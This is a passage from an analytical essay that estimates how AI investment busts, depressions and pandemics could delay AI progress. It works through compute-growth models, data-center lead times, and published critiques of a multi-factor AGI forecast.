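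| Depression: cash down 40%, lenders leave | $318 billion | 0 | $318 billion | −60% |

If lenders left but the companies stayed confident, spending would still be about twice what the four largest spent in 2024. If the companies also lost confidence, a bust confined to AI could cut spending by more than a depression would. They might well lose confidence, because their own accounts would show the same poor returns that drove lenders away. In a depression, by contrast, executives could reasonably blame weak AI sales on the economy and keep investing what they could.

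A bust that began in AI might also spread. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and the private funds that lend to them, according to the Federal Reserve. Insurers and bond funds hold much of the riskier debt. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that selling could be worse because nobody knows exactly where the losses would fall. But banks hold nearly as much capital as they ever have, which should help them absorb losses.

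If the slump did not spread beyond AI, other parts of the economy would help AI recover. Central banks could cut interest rates if inflation allowed, and hyperscalers would still earn money from advertising, shopping and office software. Neoclouds would have no such income, because AI is their only business. Lenders who had lost money on one generation of data centers would probably demand signed customers and finished buildings before funding the next. Brill reports that bond investors already prefer completed projects to ones under construction.

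## How many years of progress a funding cut would cost

In the cases above, hyperscalers cut their spending by a quarter to two-thirds. The resulting delay to an AI milestone would depend on how much the cut slows growth in computing power, and how much that slowdown in turn slows AI progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a model of the second relationship that is simple enough to work through by hand.

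One measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The research nonprofit METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew exponentially over the same years, so anyone who extends the trend is probably assuming that compute will keep growing just as fast.

### Two equations

The first equation describes what an AI can do:

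**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the length of task that the AI completes in half of its attempts, C is the compute used to train it, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The function F converts the product of A and C into a task length.

The second describes how algorithms improve:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The left side is the speed of improvement, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because β is above zero, a company has to keep adding experimental compute to improve its algorithms by the same percentage each year. In the long run, algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. By one estimate, that ratio is about 0.95 for OpenAI.

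Money for compute therefore helps twice, by paying for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations about OpenAI: its research compute and the task lengths of its models both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, both can be true only if each doubling of A × C multiplies task length by the same factor. The result is:

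**growth in task length = constant × growth in compute**

Halving the exponential growth rate of compute would halve that of task length. For example, a company whose compute triples every year would have half the growth rate if its compute tripled every two years instead.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The result depends on F keeping the same shape as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the theory is right, plotting task length against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

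A single slope relating training compute to task length explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. That was far more text than is efficient for the smallest model, so part of the early gain came from using compute more efficiently as the models grew. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The corrected slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute, with no better algorithms, lets models complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

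The check covers only two families, and most of the task lengths were estimates from scores on other benchmarks. It also tests only the first equation, not whether algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing, the more important question in a slump.

### The delays under OpenAI's plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They assume the slower rate continues indefinitely.

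| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth halved permanently at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would be four years late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay because it makes a milestone harder. An AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time can complete only shorter tasks 80% of the time.

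The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A bending curve fits those data slightly better than a straight line, and using it raises the estimated delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. That the estimate changes so much for a small improvement in fit is a good reason to treat all of these figures as rough.

The model's dates are already outdated, so it is more useful for estimating the length of a delay than for predicting a date. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's revised figures, reports that task length doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025. Going from a working day to a working month, a 21-fold increase, takes about 15 months at that pace, compared with 31 at the old one. OpenAI's compute spending has also sped up. It grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025 and is now growing about threefold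 a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### A three-year slump

OpenAI's plan describes a permanent slowdown, while a slump ends. For a slump, the model reduces to a short formula:

**delay = length of slump × (1 − growth during slump ÷ normal growth)**

If compute growth halves for three years and then returns to its old rate, progress ends up 1.5 years behind, or three years behind if growth stops completely during that time. The gap then stays the same size unless compute grows faster than its old rate. One year of growth at one and a half times that rate would recover six months.

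Cutting spending by a given percentage doesn't reduce the growth of computing power by the same percentage, because new chips add to those already installed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. The table uses that as the normal growth rate and assumes a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year and no chips wear out.

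| Spending on chips for three years | Growth in computing power | Share of normal growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as before | 18-fold | 100% | None |
| Stays level | 4.2-fold | 50% | 1.5 years |
| Falls by a quarter and stays there | 3.4-fold | 43% | 1.7 years |
| Falls by 60% and stays there | 2.3-fold | 29% | 2.1 years |
| Stops | None | 0% | 3 years |

Freezing spending would delay AI progress by a year and a half. Cutting it by 60% would add only a little over half a year to that delay, because most of the computing power lost in either case would have come from growth in spending. How long a slump lasts therefore matters more for AI progress than how far spending falls.

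A full rebound is unlikely. To return purchases to their earlier growth path in the year after a three-year freeze, companies would have to buy about twenty times as much computing power as in the year before. The chip industry could not supply that much, and even if it did, progress would still be about four months behind.

The delay from a complete stop would also build up gradually. Researchers could keep experimenting on the chips they had, and algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 and compute had been tripling every year, the two equations imply that progress would be about 2.3 years behind when growth resumes. The gap would then widen toward three years, as discoveries made during the slump matter less and less relative to later ones.

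Companies could soften a slump by giving training a larger share of their compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes about a tenth of research compute. Doubling that share would increase the length of tasks AI can complete by about 37%, which equals three months' progress on the old trend. But it would leave less compute for experiments, and a company can't keep doubling the share for long.

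### Why a cut shows late and takes long to undo

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow even without a slump. Investors facing very uncertain returns prefer to expand in stages, building, selling and then deciding whether to build more. Each stage takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to make:

| What the company needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
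|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Edelman and Ho instead expect it to reach that level around 2035. The delay is longer than the two additional years of lead time would suggest, because investors wait at every stage and the waits add up.

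The slowdown Edelman and Ho expected has not yet appeared. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect could be half as large as they estimate, though in that passage they give the full effect as eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

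The lead times are less disputable than the forecast, and they affect when a slump would slow growth in computing power. Suppose lenders pull back at the start of 2028 and return two years later. Owners would still finish many nearly complete sites, so computing power might keep growing well into 2029. New sites started in 2030 would open between 2031 and 2033, so the slowest growth would come mostly after the slump had ended. The slump might barely affect a forecast for the end of 2029, but it would clearly affect one for 2032.

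Chip orders shorten this lag because companies place them only about six months ahead, so a company can finish a building and leave it half empty. In 2009, Google cut its capital spending by two-thirds within a year. Idle builders and equipment makers would also speed up the recovery. But a chip factory that nobody started in 2028 would still be four or five years away when demand returned.

### Progress without more compute

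The model excludes by assumption what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress speeds up with no additional chips. This can't happen in the model because its second equation makes experimental compute the only driver of research. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say that their model holds, at best, until such a process begins.

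An appendix adds researchers' labor as a second input. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%, so a three-year slump delays progress by 1.35 years instead of 1.5. If the slump slowed hiring as much as compute, the delay would again be 1.5 years.

The same equations can be used to estimate how much AI researchers would have to contribute to offset a slump. If compute had been tripling every year and its growth halved, effective research labor would have to grow by an additional factor of about three every year. A one-time doubling of researchers' productivity would eventually lengthen the tasks AI can complete by only about 22%, or two months' progress on the old trend.

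Current estimates of AI's effect on research are roughly that size. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold from Anthropic and around twofold from a METR study, and notes that both come with strong warnings. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code plausibly means researchers get more than twice as much done. Gains like these could offset a slump only if they kept multiplying. AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, although a company that lost customers in a slump would have spare chips.

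Recent trends suggest, as a rough test, that AI progress does not simply follow chip sales. AI chip capacity grew sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since, which is half the exponential rate. Yet growth in the length of tasks AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024, and growth in a broader index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

That is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Chips sold in 2023 took time to install and use, so the surge in sales may have contributed to the faster progress of 2024. The leading companies' compute has also grown faster than the world's. Progress sped up just as companies began training models to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute each time a model is used. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of four measures, a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside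 tools.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. World chip sales did not accelerate similarly, and under the usual scaling laws each further reduction in loss should take more compute than the one before. So something other than chips must have contributed, and AI's help with research is an obvious candidate.

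A LessWrong user offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. The published record fits this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

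Even a real acceleration in loss can't be converted into years of progress, because capability can rise while loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because of later training, according to Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Among open-weight models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the best models improve. Loss also seems to change without a matching change in capability. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) that loss has broken from its trend in 2026 while two capability indexes have not, and that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs.

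Progress outside pretraining also needs compute, since later training uses a lot of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that both speed-ups may come from large-scale training in reasoning. If so, a new and expensive method caused the acceleration, and AI-run research need not have contributed much.

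All these measurements come from years when the leading companies' computing power grew severalfold annually. They suggest that progress can outrun chip growth for a while, but they aren't evidence of how fast AI would improve if computing power stood still. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the progress lost in a three-year slump that freezes or cuts spending. The low end assumes that about a third of progress would continue regardless of compute growth. The loss might be a few months if AI research began to speed itself up, and it could be well over two years if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real.

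### The dispute over a crash

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would lengthen AI timelines only modestly. He thought a 50% fall might add a couple of years to his own estimate. Part of that would be a delay caused by the crash, which would leave less money to invest. The rest would be a revision to his forecast, since falling prices could mean that investors expected AI to spread more slowly.

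A reader replied that AI depends on investment more than most technologies do. Its progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which requires exponential growth in funding and in the number of people joining the field. By contrast, the reader said, a crash would hardly have slowed development of the iPhone, because in 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it. The model from Whitfill and colleagues supports this reply, because in it the rate of progress halves even if spending stays level.

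Todd agreed that AI would slow down a lot if investment fell and stayed down. But he said share prices can crash without investment falling, particularly because the hyperscalers' revenue doesn't depend much on the business cycle. In 2022, Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while its capital spending rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion. However, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders could not have stopped the increase.

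Todd acknowledges that this part of his answer has become weaker. More of the spending now depends on debt, and the hyperscalers' capital spending is much larger relative to their revenue than in 2024. Amazon and Alphabet now spend more than their businesses bring in, so they need outside money to keep building at the same rate, and a crash would make that money harder to raise.

He also argued that past investment had already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut might not take effect for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have attracted more money. This persuaded the reader, who had feared a spiral in which lower investment slowed AI and slower AI drove away more investment. The lag interrupts that spiral only if better models bring investors back. That might well happen after a panic in the credit markets. But if investors had left because customers would not pay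 enough for AI, better models would help only if they persuaded customers to pay more.

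## Combining the estimates into one probability

The risk of derailment depends on how often shocks happen, how long they delay AI, and how much delay the forecast allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined the last two into one judgment for each type of shock, the share of pandemics or depressions that would delay transformative AGI past 2043. Their calculation can be reproduced by hand, and the same steps work for a forecast that ends much sooner.

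### The 2023 calculation

| Shock | Annual rate | Chance over 20 years | Share that derails | Chance of derailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 18% | About 27% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | – | About 3% | – | 5% |
| Depression | 0.5% | About 10% | 50% | 5% |

The 27% comes from dividing the 5% chance of derailment by the 18.2% chance of a pandemic. The same division gives no sensible share for engineered pandemics, so that 5% is best treated as a direct guess about derailment.

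The chance that neither kind of pandemic derails transformative AGI is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Multiplying this by the 95% chance that a depression doesn't derail it gives 85.5%, which leaves a 14.5% chance that at least one of these shocks does.

That hardly affects the essay's overall estimate of 0.4%, even though it sounds substantial. The next table shows, for each of the ten factors, what the estimate would be if that factor alone were certain to go well.

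| Factor | Probability | Overall answer if this factor were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
| AGI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 0.67% |
| Much larger production of chips and power | 46% | 0.87% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.44% |
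| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.42% |

Removing pandemics and depressions from the calculation raises the overall probability from 0.40% to 0.47%. Changing the running-cost factor alone would raise it to 2.5%. A reader can therefore accept the figures for pandemics and depressions but think the overall probability is far too low, or dispute those figures but accept the overall probability.

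For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the chance of avoiding derailment to 95% for pandemics and 98% for depressions, because even a delay of decades would leave time to finish. If annual rates stayed the same, the chance of a severe natural pandemic between 2023 and 2100 would be 54%, and the chance of a depression would be 32%. Even if natural pandemics accounted for the whole 5% risk, they would derail transformative AGI in fewer than one in ten of the cases where they occurred. Depressions would do so in about one in sixteen, down from one in two.

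Although these risks are smaller, they change the result more. The essay's overall estimate for 2100 is 41%, and removing both shocks would raise it by 3 percentage points, to 44%. Removing them would raise the 2043 estimate by only 0.07 points, because that estimate is much lower to begin with.

### The delays behind the 27% and the 50%

If half of depressions would derail transformative AGI, the length of delay this implies depends on when transformative AGI would otherwise have arrived. Sanders explained in an online discussion of the essay that he and Allyn-Feuer think it is unlikely to arrive by 2043, so if it did, it would probably do so near the end of the period, leaving few years to absorb a delay.

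In the same discussion, Sanders guessed "without much thought" that the chance might be 3% by 2053. Ten more years would help developers to build factories, collect training data and recover from rare setbacks. A rise from 0.4% to 3% in ten years is growth of about 22% a year. If the chance also grew at that rate before 2043, then:

**share derailed = 1 − 1.22^(−delay in years)**

The table compares this with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, with the probability rising by about 2 percentage points a year. In both columns, the shock comes before the milestone.

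| Length of delay | Share derailed, using Sanders's guesses for 2043 | Share derailed, using the survey for 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 4% |
| 1.5 years | 26% | 6% |
| 2 years | 33% | 8% |
| 3.5 years | 50% | 14% |

The 27% for natural pandemics therefore implies a delay of about 1.6 years, which is within the range of six months to two years suggested earlier for a severe pandemic. The 50% for depressions implies a delay of about three and a half years, whereas a three-year slump would probably delay progress by one to two years. A depression could last longer than three years, so 50% is possible, but something between a fifth and a third fits the evidence better.

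The second column shows how much these shares depend on the rest of the forecast. A delay of a year and a half would derail about a quarter of the successes that Sanders expects by 2043, but only 6% of those the surveyed researchers expect by 2047. The researchers' forecast spreads success over many years, so most of the successes would still come by 2047 despite the delay. Forecasters who disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about when transformative AGI will arrive should therefore not use their shares unchanged.

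### Delays that add up

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to treating each kind of shock as a separate hurdle. He asked what event the essay's 70% for war referred to, since a war over Taiwan would not make AGI impossible. In his view, wars and other disruptions just lengthen the time needed, so a forecaster should add up the delays and check whether enough time remains. He also thought that a forecaster who lists reasons for delay should list reasons for faster progress.

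Christiano compared the problem to a sum of five random numbers. Each number has an even chance of being above its average, so the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. But the sum has an even chance of being above its average, because a high number can make up for a low one. He first used this comparison for the technical steps, and later conceded that it was partly unfair to the section on running costs, which does cover very efficient algorithms.

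Sanders replied that the essay's figures are chances of avoiding a delay past 2043, and that he expects most wars, pandemics and depressions not to cause such a delay. He also confirmed Christiano's guess that the technical factors are conditional on nothing unusual happening in the world. He and Allyn-Feuer had estimated the disruptions separately because they found that easier than including them in one large judgment.

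This reply addresses the charge that the essay treats every disaster as fatal, but not the problem of delays that matter only in combination. Suppose a milestone has two years of slack, a pandemic would delay it by one year, and a depression would delay it by a year and a half. Neither shock alone would derail the forecast, so both factors would be 100% and the calculation would show no risk. But the two together would cause a delay of two and a half years, which exceeds the slack.

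If pandemics and depressions are independent, this gap is small. At the essay's rates, the chance of both is about 1.7% over twenty years and 0.04% over three. Christiano's objection matters much more if one shock tends to cause the other.

His point about faster progress affects a different number. Lucky algorithmic progress could make up for a delay and so prevent a derailment, but it could also let a milestone arrive on time that would have been late even without a shock. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher who commented on the essay, called the second case "rerailment". His examples were an international race to AGI, an expensive superintelligent AI that supplies the missing breakthroughs, and rapid economic growth that greatly increases investment. He argued that if a depression could derail transformative AGI, a boom could put it back on schedule in much the same way.

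Ngo tried giving each of the three cases a 5% chance of putting transformative AGI back on schedule, which raises the essay's answer from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the answer would be around 3%. He acknowledged that the two kinds of surprise are not symmetrical, because it is harder to make up a delay of decades than to lose a margin of a few months. Sanders agreed that the essay had left these cases out and that including them was very reasonable.

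That is a serious weakness in the 0.4%, though not in the 14.5%. The chance that a pandemic or depression causes a missed date stays the same even if a boom might let other late milestones arrive on time. But someone who wants to know whether AI will arrive by a certain date has to consider both delays and speedups, and some past shocks have helped. COVID-19, for instance, increased spending on chips.

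### Whether AGI already exists when the shock comes

Ngo also criticized the essay for confusing the order of events. Its five technical factors multiply to about 1%, and its five derailment factors imply a 62% chance that something goes wrong. If the five technical steps had happened by 2043, they would very likely have happened just before then, leaving almost no time for anything to go wrong, so the 62% would be much too high.

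He considered a more charitable reading, in which the first five steps would have happened if nothing had disrupted them. A pandemic in 2025 could then count as a derailment. But he thought the essay did not keep to this reading, because it often assumes that AGI already exists when it discusses the disruptions, including the risk that somebody creates a pandemic.

Sanders answered that the charitable reading was correct, and that the derailments come before transformative AGI, in a world that would otherwise be on the way to it. He and Allyn-Feuer expect less capable or more expensive AGI to exist for quite some time before transformative AGI, so a disruption can happen between the two.

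The order in which dangerous AI and transformative AGI arrive matters much more for engineered pandemics than for natural ones, whose rate depends little on AI. A 5% chance of derailment over twenty years is a constant annual risk of about 0.26%. If AI capable enough to raise the risk existed only for the last five years, nearly all of the 5% would have to fall in those years, at about 1% a year. The essay's figure is therefore more believable if dangerous AI arrives long before transformative AGI, and hard to defend if they arrive within a year or two of each other.

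The same problem could make the estimated risk of depression too high. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, argued that a depression should be far less likely than usual in a world where AI was already doing a fifth of today's work. He also doubted that half of depressions would derail transformative AGI, because he saw no slowdown in patents, research papers or the size of AI models after past financial crises. He guessed that one in ten would, which would raise the depression factor from 95% to 99% and the overall probability from 0.40% to 0.42%.

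Grunewald's evidence is weaker for the late 2020s than for the past. Patent applications fell sharply in the Great Depression, and AI models were cheap to train during the 2008 crisis. Rapid automation might also cause a slump if it put many people out of work or if investors had overpaid for it. One in ten is probably too low for a forecast that leaves little room for delay, though it would be reasonable for one that leaves several years.

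### Conditional probabilities and short timelines

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Several readers thought their essay was an example of what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster lists the stages required for an event to happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number.

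Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the American election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. By late March 2016 he had passed four, so the same figures would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was stronger than Silver had believed, so the estimates for the later stages should have risen.

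In *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of how multi-stage estimates go wrong, which begins with the need to multiply conditional probabilities. For each stage, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages went well. But Kaufman thinks it is too early to call the method a fallacy based on two examples. He points out that people often estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the total.

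Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional, and they adjusted some of them for that reason. Critics doubt that they adjusted them enough, mainly for the technical steps. For example, if someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI, those algorithms should help make chips and software cheaper. Success in AI research is much weaker evidence about whether a new influenza virus will appear. The pandemic factor is therefore among those that this criticism affects least. The depression factor is somewhat more affected because AI could change the economy.

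The objection that matters most in 2026 comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves, who advise cutting the derailment risks if transformative AGI is near. Sanders repeated in the discussion that such events would struggle to derail a technology that arrived early and with years to spare. An early arrival leaves less time for a shock and more time to recover from one:

| Transformative AGI due, without a shock | Chance of a severe natural pandemic or depression first | Delay needed to miss 2043 |
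|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | 7% | More than 12 years |
| End of 2042 | 21% | More than 1 year |

The rates come from the essay and are counted from the end of 2026. In the first row, almost no plausible pandemic or depression would cause a derailment by 2043. The 14.5% therefore applies only to someone who shares the authors' view that transformative AGI is a long way off.

### The same rates over three years

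Many current forecasts end within a few years, and some leave almost no room for delay. A three-year forecast uses the same annual rates over a shorter period. The 5% risk from engineered pandemics is not given as an annual rate, but spreading it evenly over twenty years gives 0.26% a year, or 0.8% over three years.

| Shock | Chance over three years | Derailment, using the 2023 shares | Derailment, if every shock derails |
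|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Engineered pandemic | – | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Depression | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| At least one | – | **2.3%** | **5.2%** |

The essay's rates therefore imply a risk of about 2.3% over three years, or about 5% for a milestone due on the last possible day. A 60% forecast that assumed no shocks would fall to 58.6% in the first case and 57% in the second.

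The essay's shares were chosen for a twenty-year forecast, but they turn out to be reasonable for a three-year one too. Suppose a shock delays progress by a year and a half, and the shock and the milestone are each equally likely to come at any point in the three years. The shock derails the forecast only if the milestone is due in the second half of the period, which has a 50% chance, and the shock comes before it, which then has a 75% chance on average. The share is 0.50 × 0.75, or about 38%, which is between the essay's 27% for natural pandemics and 50% for depressions.

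The 5% is too high for most forecasts, even those without slack. A slump in the final months would come too late to delay a milestone due at the end of the period, because companies would still be finishing data centers and using the chips they had. If only shocks in the first two years could matter, the 5.2% would fall to 3.5%. For the case with a year-and-a-half delay, the share would fall from 38% to 21% if the shock took a year to have any effect.

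### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one thing about the three-year calculation. The first two changes to the rates use historical figures. The others are illustrations, since no study has estimated how often depressions of a given size, or busts confined to AI, would delay an AI milestone.

| Change | Using the 2023 shares | If every shock derails |
|---|---|---|
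| None | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Natural pandemics at 0.1% a year | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Depressions at 1.3% a year | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Depressions at 2.6% a year (illustration) | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| AI busts added at 2% a year, half of which derail (illustration) | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| AI busts added at 5% a year, half of which derail (illustration) | 9.3% | 18.7% |

Cutting the rate of natural pandemics to a tenth lowers the risk in the first column by only 0.7 percentage points, because depressions and engineered pandemics account for the rest.

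The two rows on depressions show how much a broader definition can change the answer. The 1.3% is the upper estimate for worldwide depressions in peacetime. The 2.6% is the rate for single countries not at war, and it is only an illustration because many of those countries hardly matter to AI.

A broader definition also includes milder events, so the share that derails a forecast should fall as the rate rises. American recessions begin in roughly 12% of years, which gives a 32% chance of at least one starting within three years. If half of them derailed a forecast, as the essay assumes for depressions, recessions alone would create a 16% risk. If one in twenty did, the risk would be 1.6%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the share of recessions assumed to derail a forecast, which nobody has measured.

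AI busts have their own row because the essay leaves them out. Of the four investment collapses since 1873, one was part of the Great Depression, which the depression factor already covers. The other three give a rate of about 2% a year. Including AI busts at that rate raises the total from 2.3% to 5.2%. The 5% rate is an invented figure that represents the view that AI companies' heavy borrowing in 2026 makes a bust unusually likely.

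Probably fewer than half of such busts would derail a three-year forecast, because a funding cut takes time to slow AI. With the 21% share calculated above for a delayed effect, the two totals for busts would be 3.5% and 5.2%, still well above 2.3%. For a near-term forecast, the most important unknown is therefore probably how investors will behave, and better estimates of pandemics would help less.

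### When a pandemic causes the depression

The calculations so far multiply the chances of escaping each shock, which assumes the shocks are independent. A commenter, zchuang, suspected that the essay counted the same troubles several times, because one disaster can lead to the next. The First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, for example, were heavily dependent on one another.

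Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past hundred years or so seemed fairly independent to him. He added that he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate each risk on the assumption that the others did not happen. The first part of this answer is debatable, since the 1918 influenza spread during a world war. The second part is the better defense, because multiplication is correct for connected events as long as the second probability is conditional on the first:

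**P(neither derails) = P(no pandemic derails) × P(no depression derails, given that no pandemic does)**

The depression figure must therefore leave out depressions that a pandemic causes. The essay's figure does, because it comes from the Great Depression alone, and no pandemic caused that. A rate based on a longer list of depressions might include pandemic-caused ones, since the list could contain the slumps of 2020.

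Suppose, as an illustration, that half of all severe natural pandemics cause a depression. Out of 10,000 three-year periods, at the essay's rates:

- 297 have a severe natural pandemic, and about half of these also have a depression that it causes.
- 149 have a depression from some other cause.
- 442 have at least one of the two shocks, since about four periods have both a pandemic and an unrelated depression.

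The count of 442 periods with a shock does not depend on how many pandemics cause depressions. Mistakenly treating all of the roughly 296 depressions as independent of the pandemics would raise the count to 584, or 5.8% of periods instead of 4.4%.

So the connection matters most for a forecast with enough slack to survive one shock but not two, and does not affect a forecast that any single shock would derail. If pandemics and depressions were independent, only about four of the 10,000 periods would have both, but if half of pandemics caused a depression, about 150 would. A forecast with two years of slack might then have a 1.5% risk of derailment that the separate factors would not include, which makes Christiano's advice to add up delays much more important.

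For forecasts between these extremes, the effect depends on what the 27% share already covers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count recession among a pandemic's effects, so their share probably covers an ordinary recession. If it also covers depressions, the three-year total stays at 2.3%. If it doesn't, and a depression following a pandemic has its own 50% chance of derailing the forecast, the total rises to 2.8%.

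A bust in AI shares could likewise help cause a depression. A forecaster can again avoid double counting by counting each chain of events once, under the event that started it, and then estimating how long the whole chain would delay AI. A forecaster who prefers separate factors should at least make sure that no historical year is counted in two of them.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
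|---|---|
| Using the chance of no shock as the chance of a shock | The chance over several years is higher than the annual rate times the number of years |
| Treating every shock as a derailment | The forecast has years of slack, but the chance of a missed date equals the chance of a shock |
| Broadening a definition without changing the share that derails | Mild recessions delay AI as often as depressions |
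| Using a twenty-year risk for a short forecast | The allowance for shocks stays the same as the deadline approaches |
| Subtracting shocks twice | The original forecast had no "assume no disruption" condition |
| Counting one chain of events under two headings | The year 2020 appears in both the pandemic rate and the depression rate |
| Ignoring combined delays | Each shock fits within the slack, so the risk comes out as zero |
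| Multiplying unconditional probabilities | The later factors would be the same if the earlier steps had failed |
| Assuming that powerful AI already exists | The period starts today, but the risk in every year depends on AI that nobody has built |
| Listing only setbacks | Every event on the list lowers the forecast |
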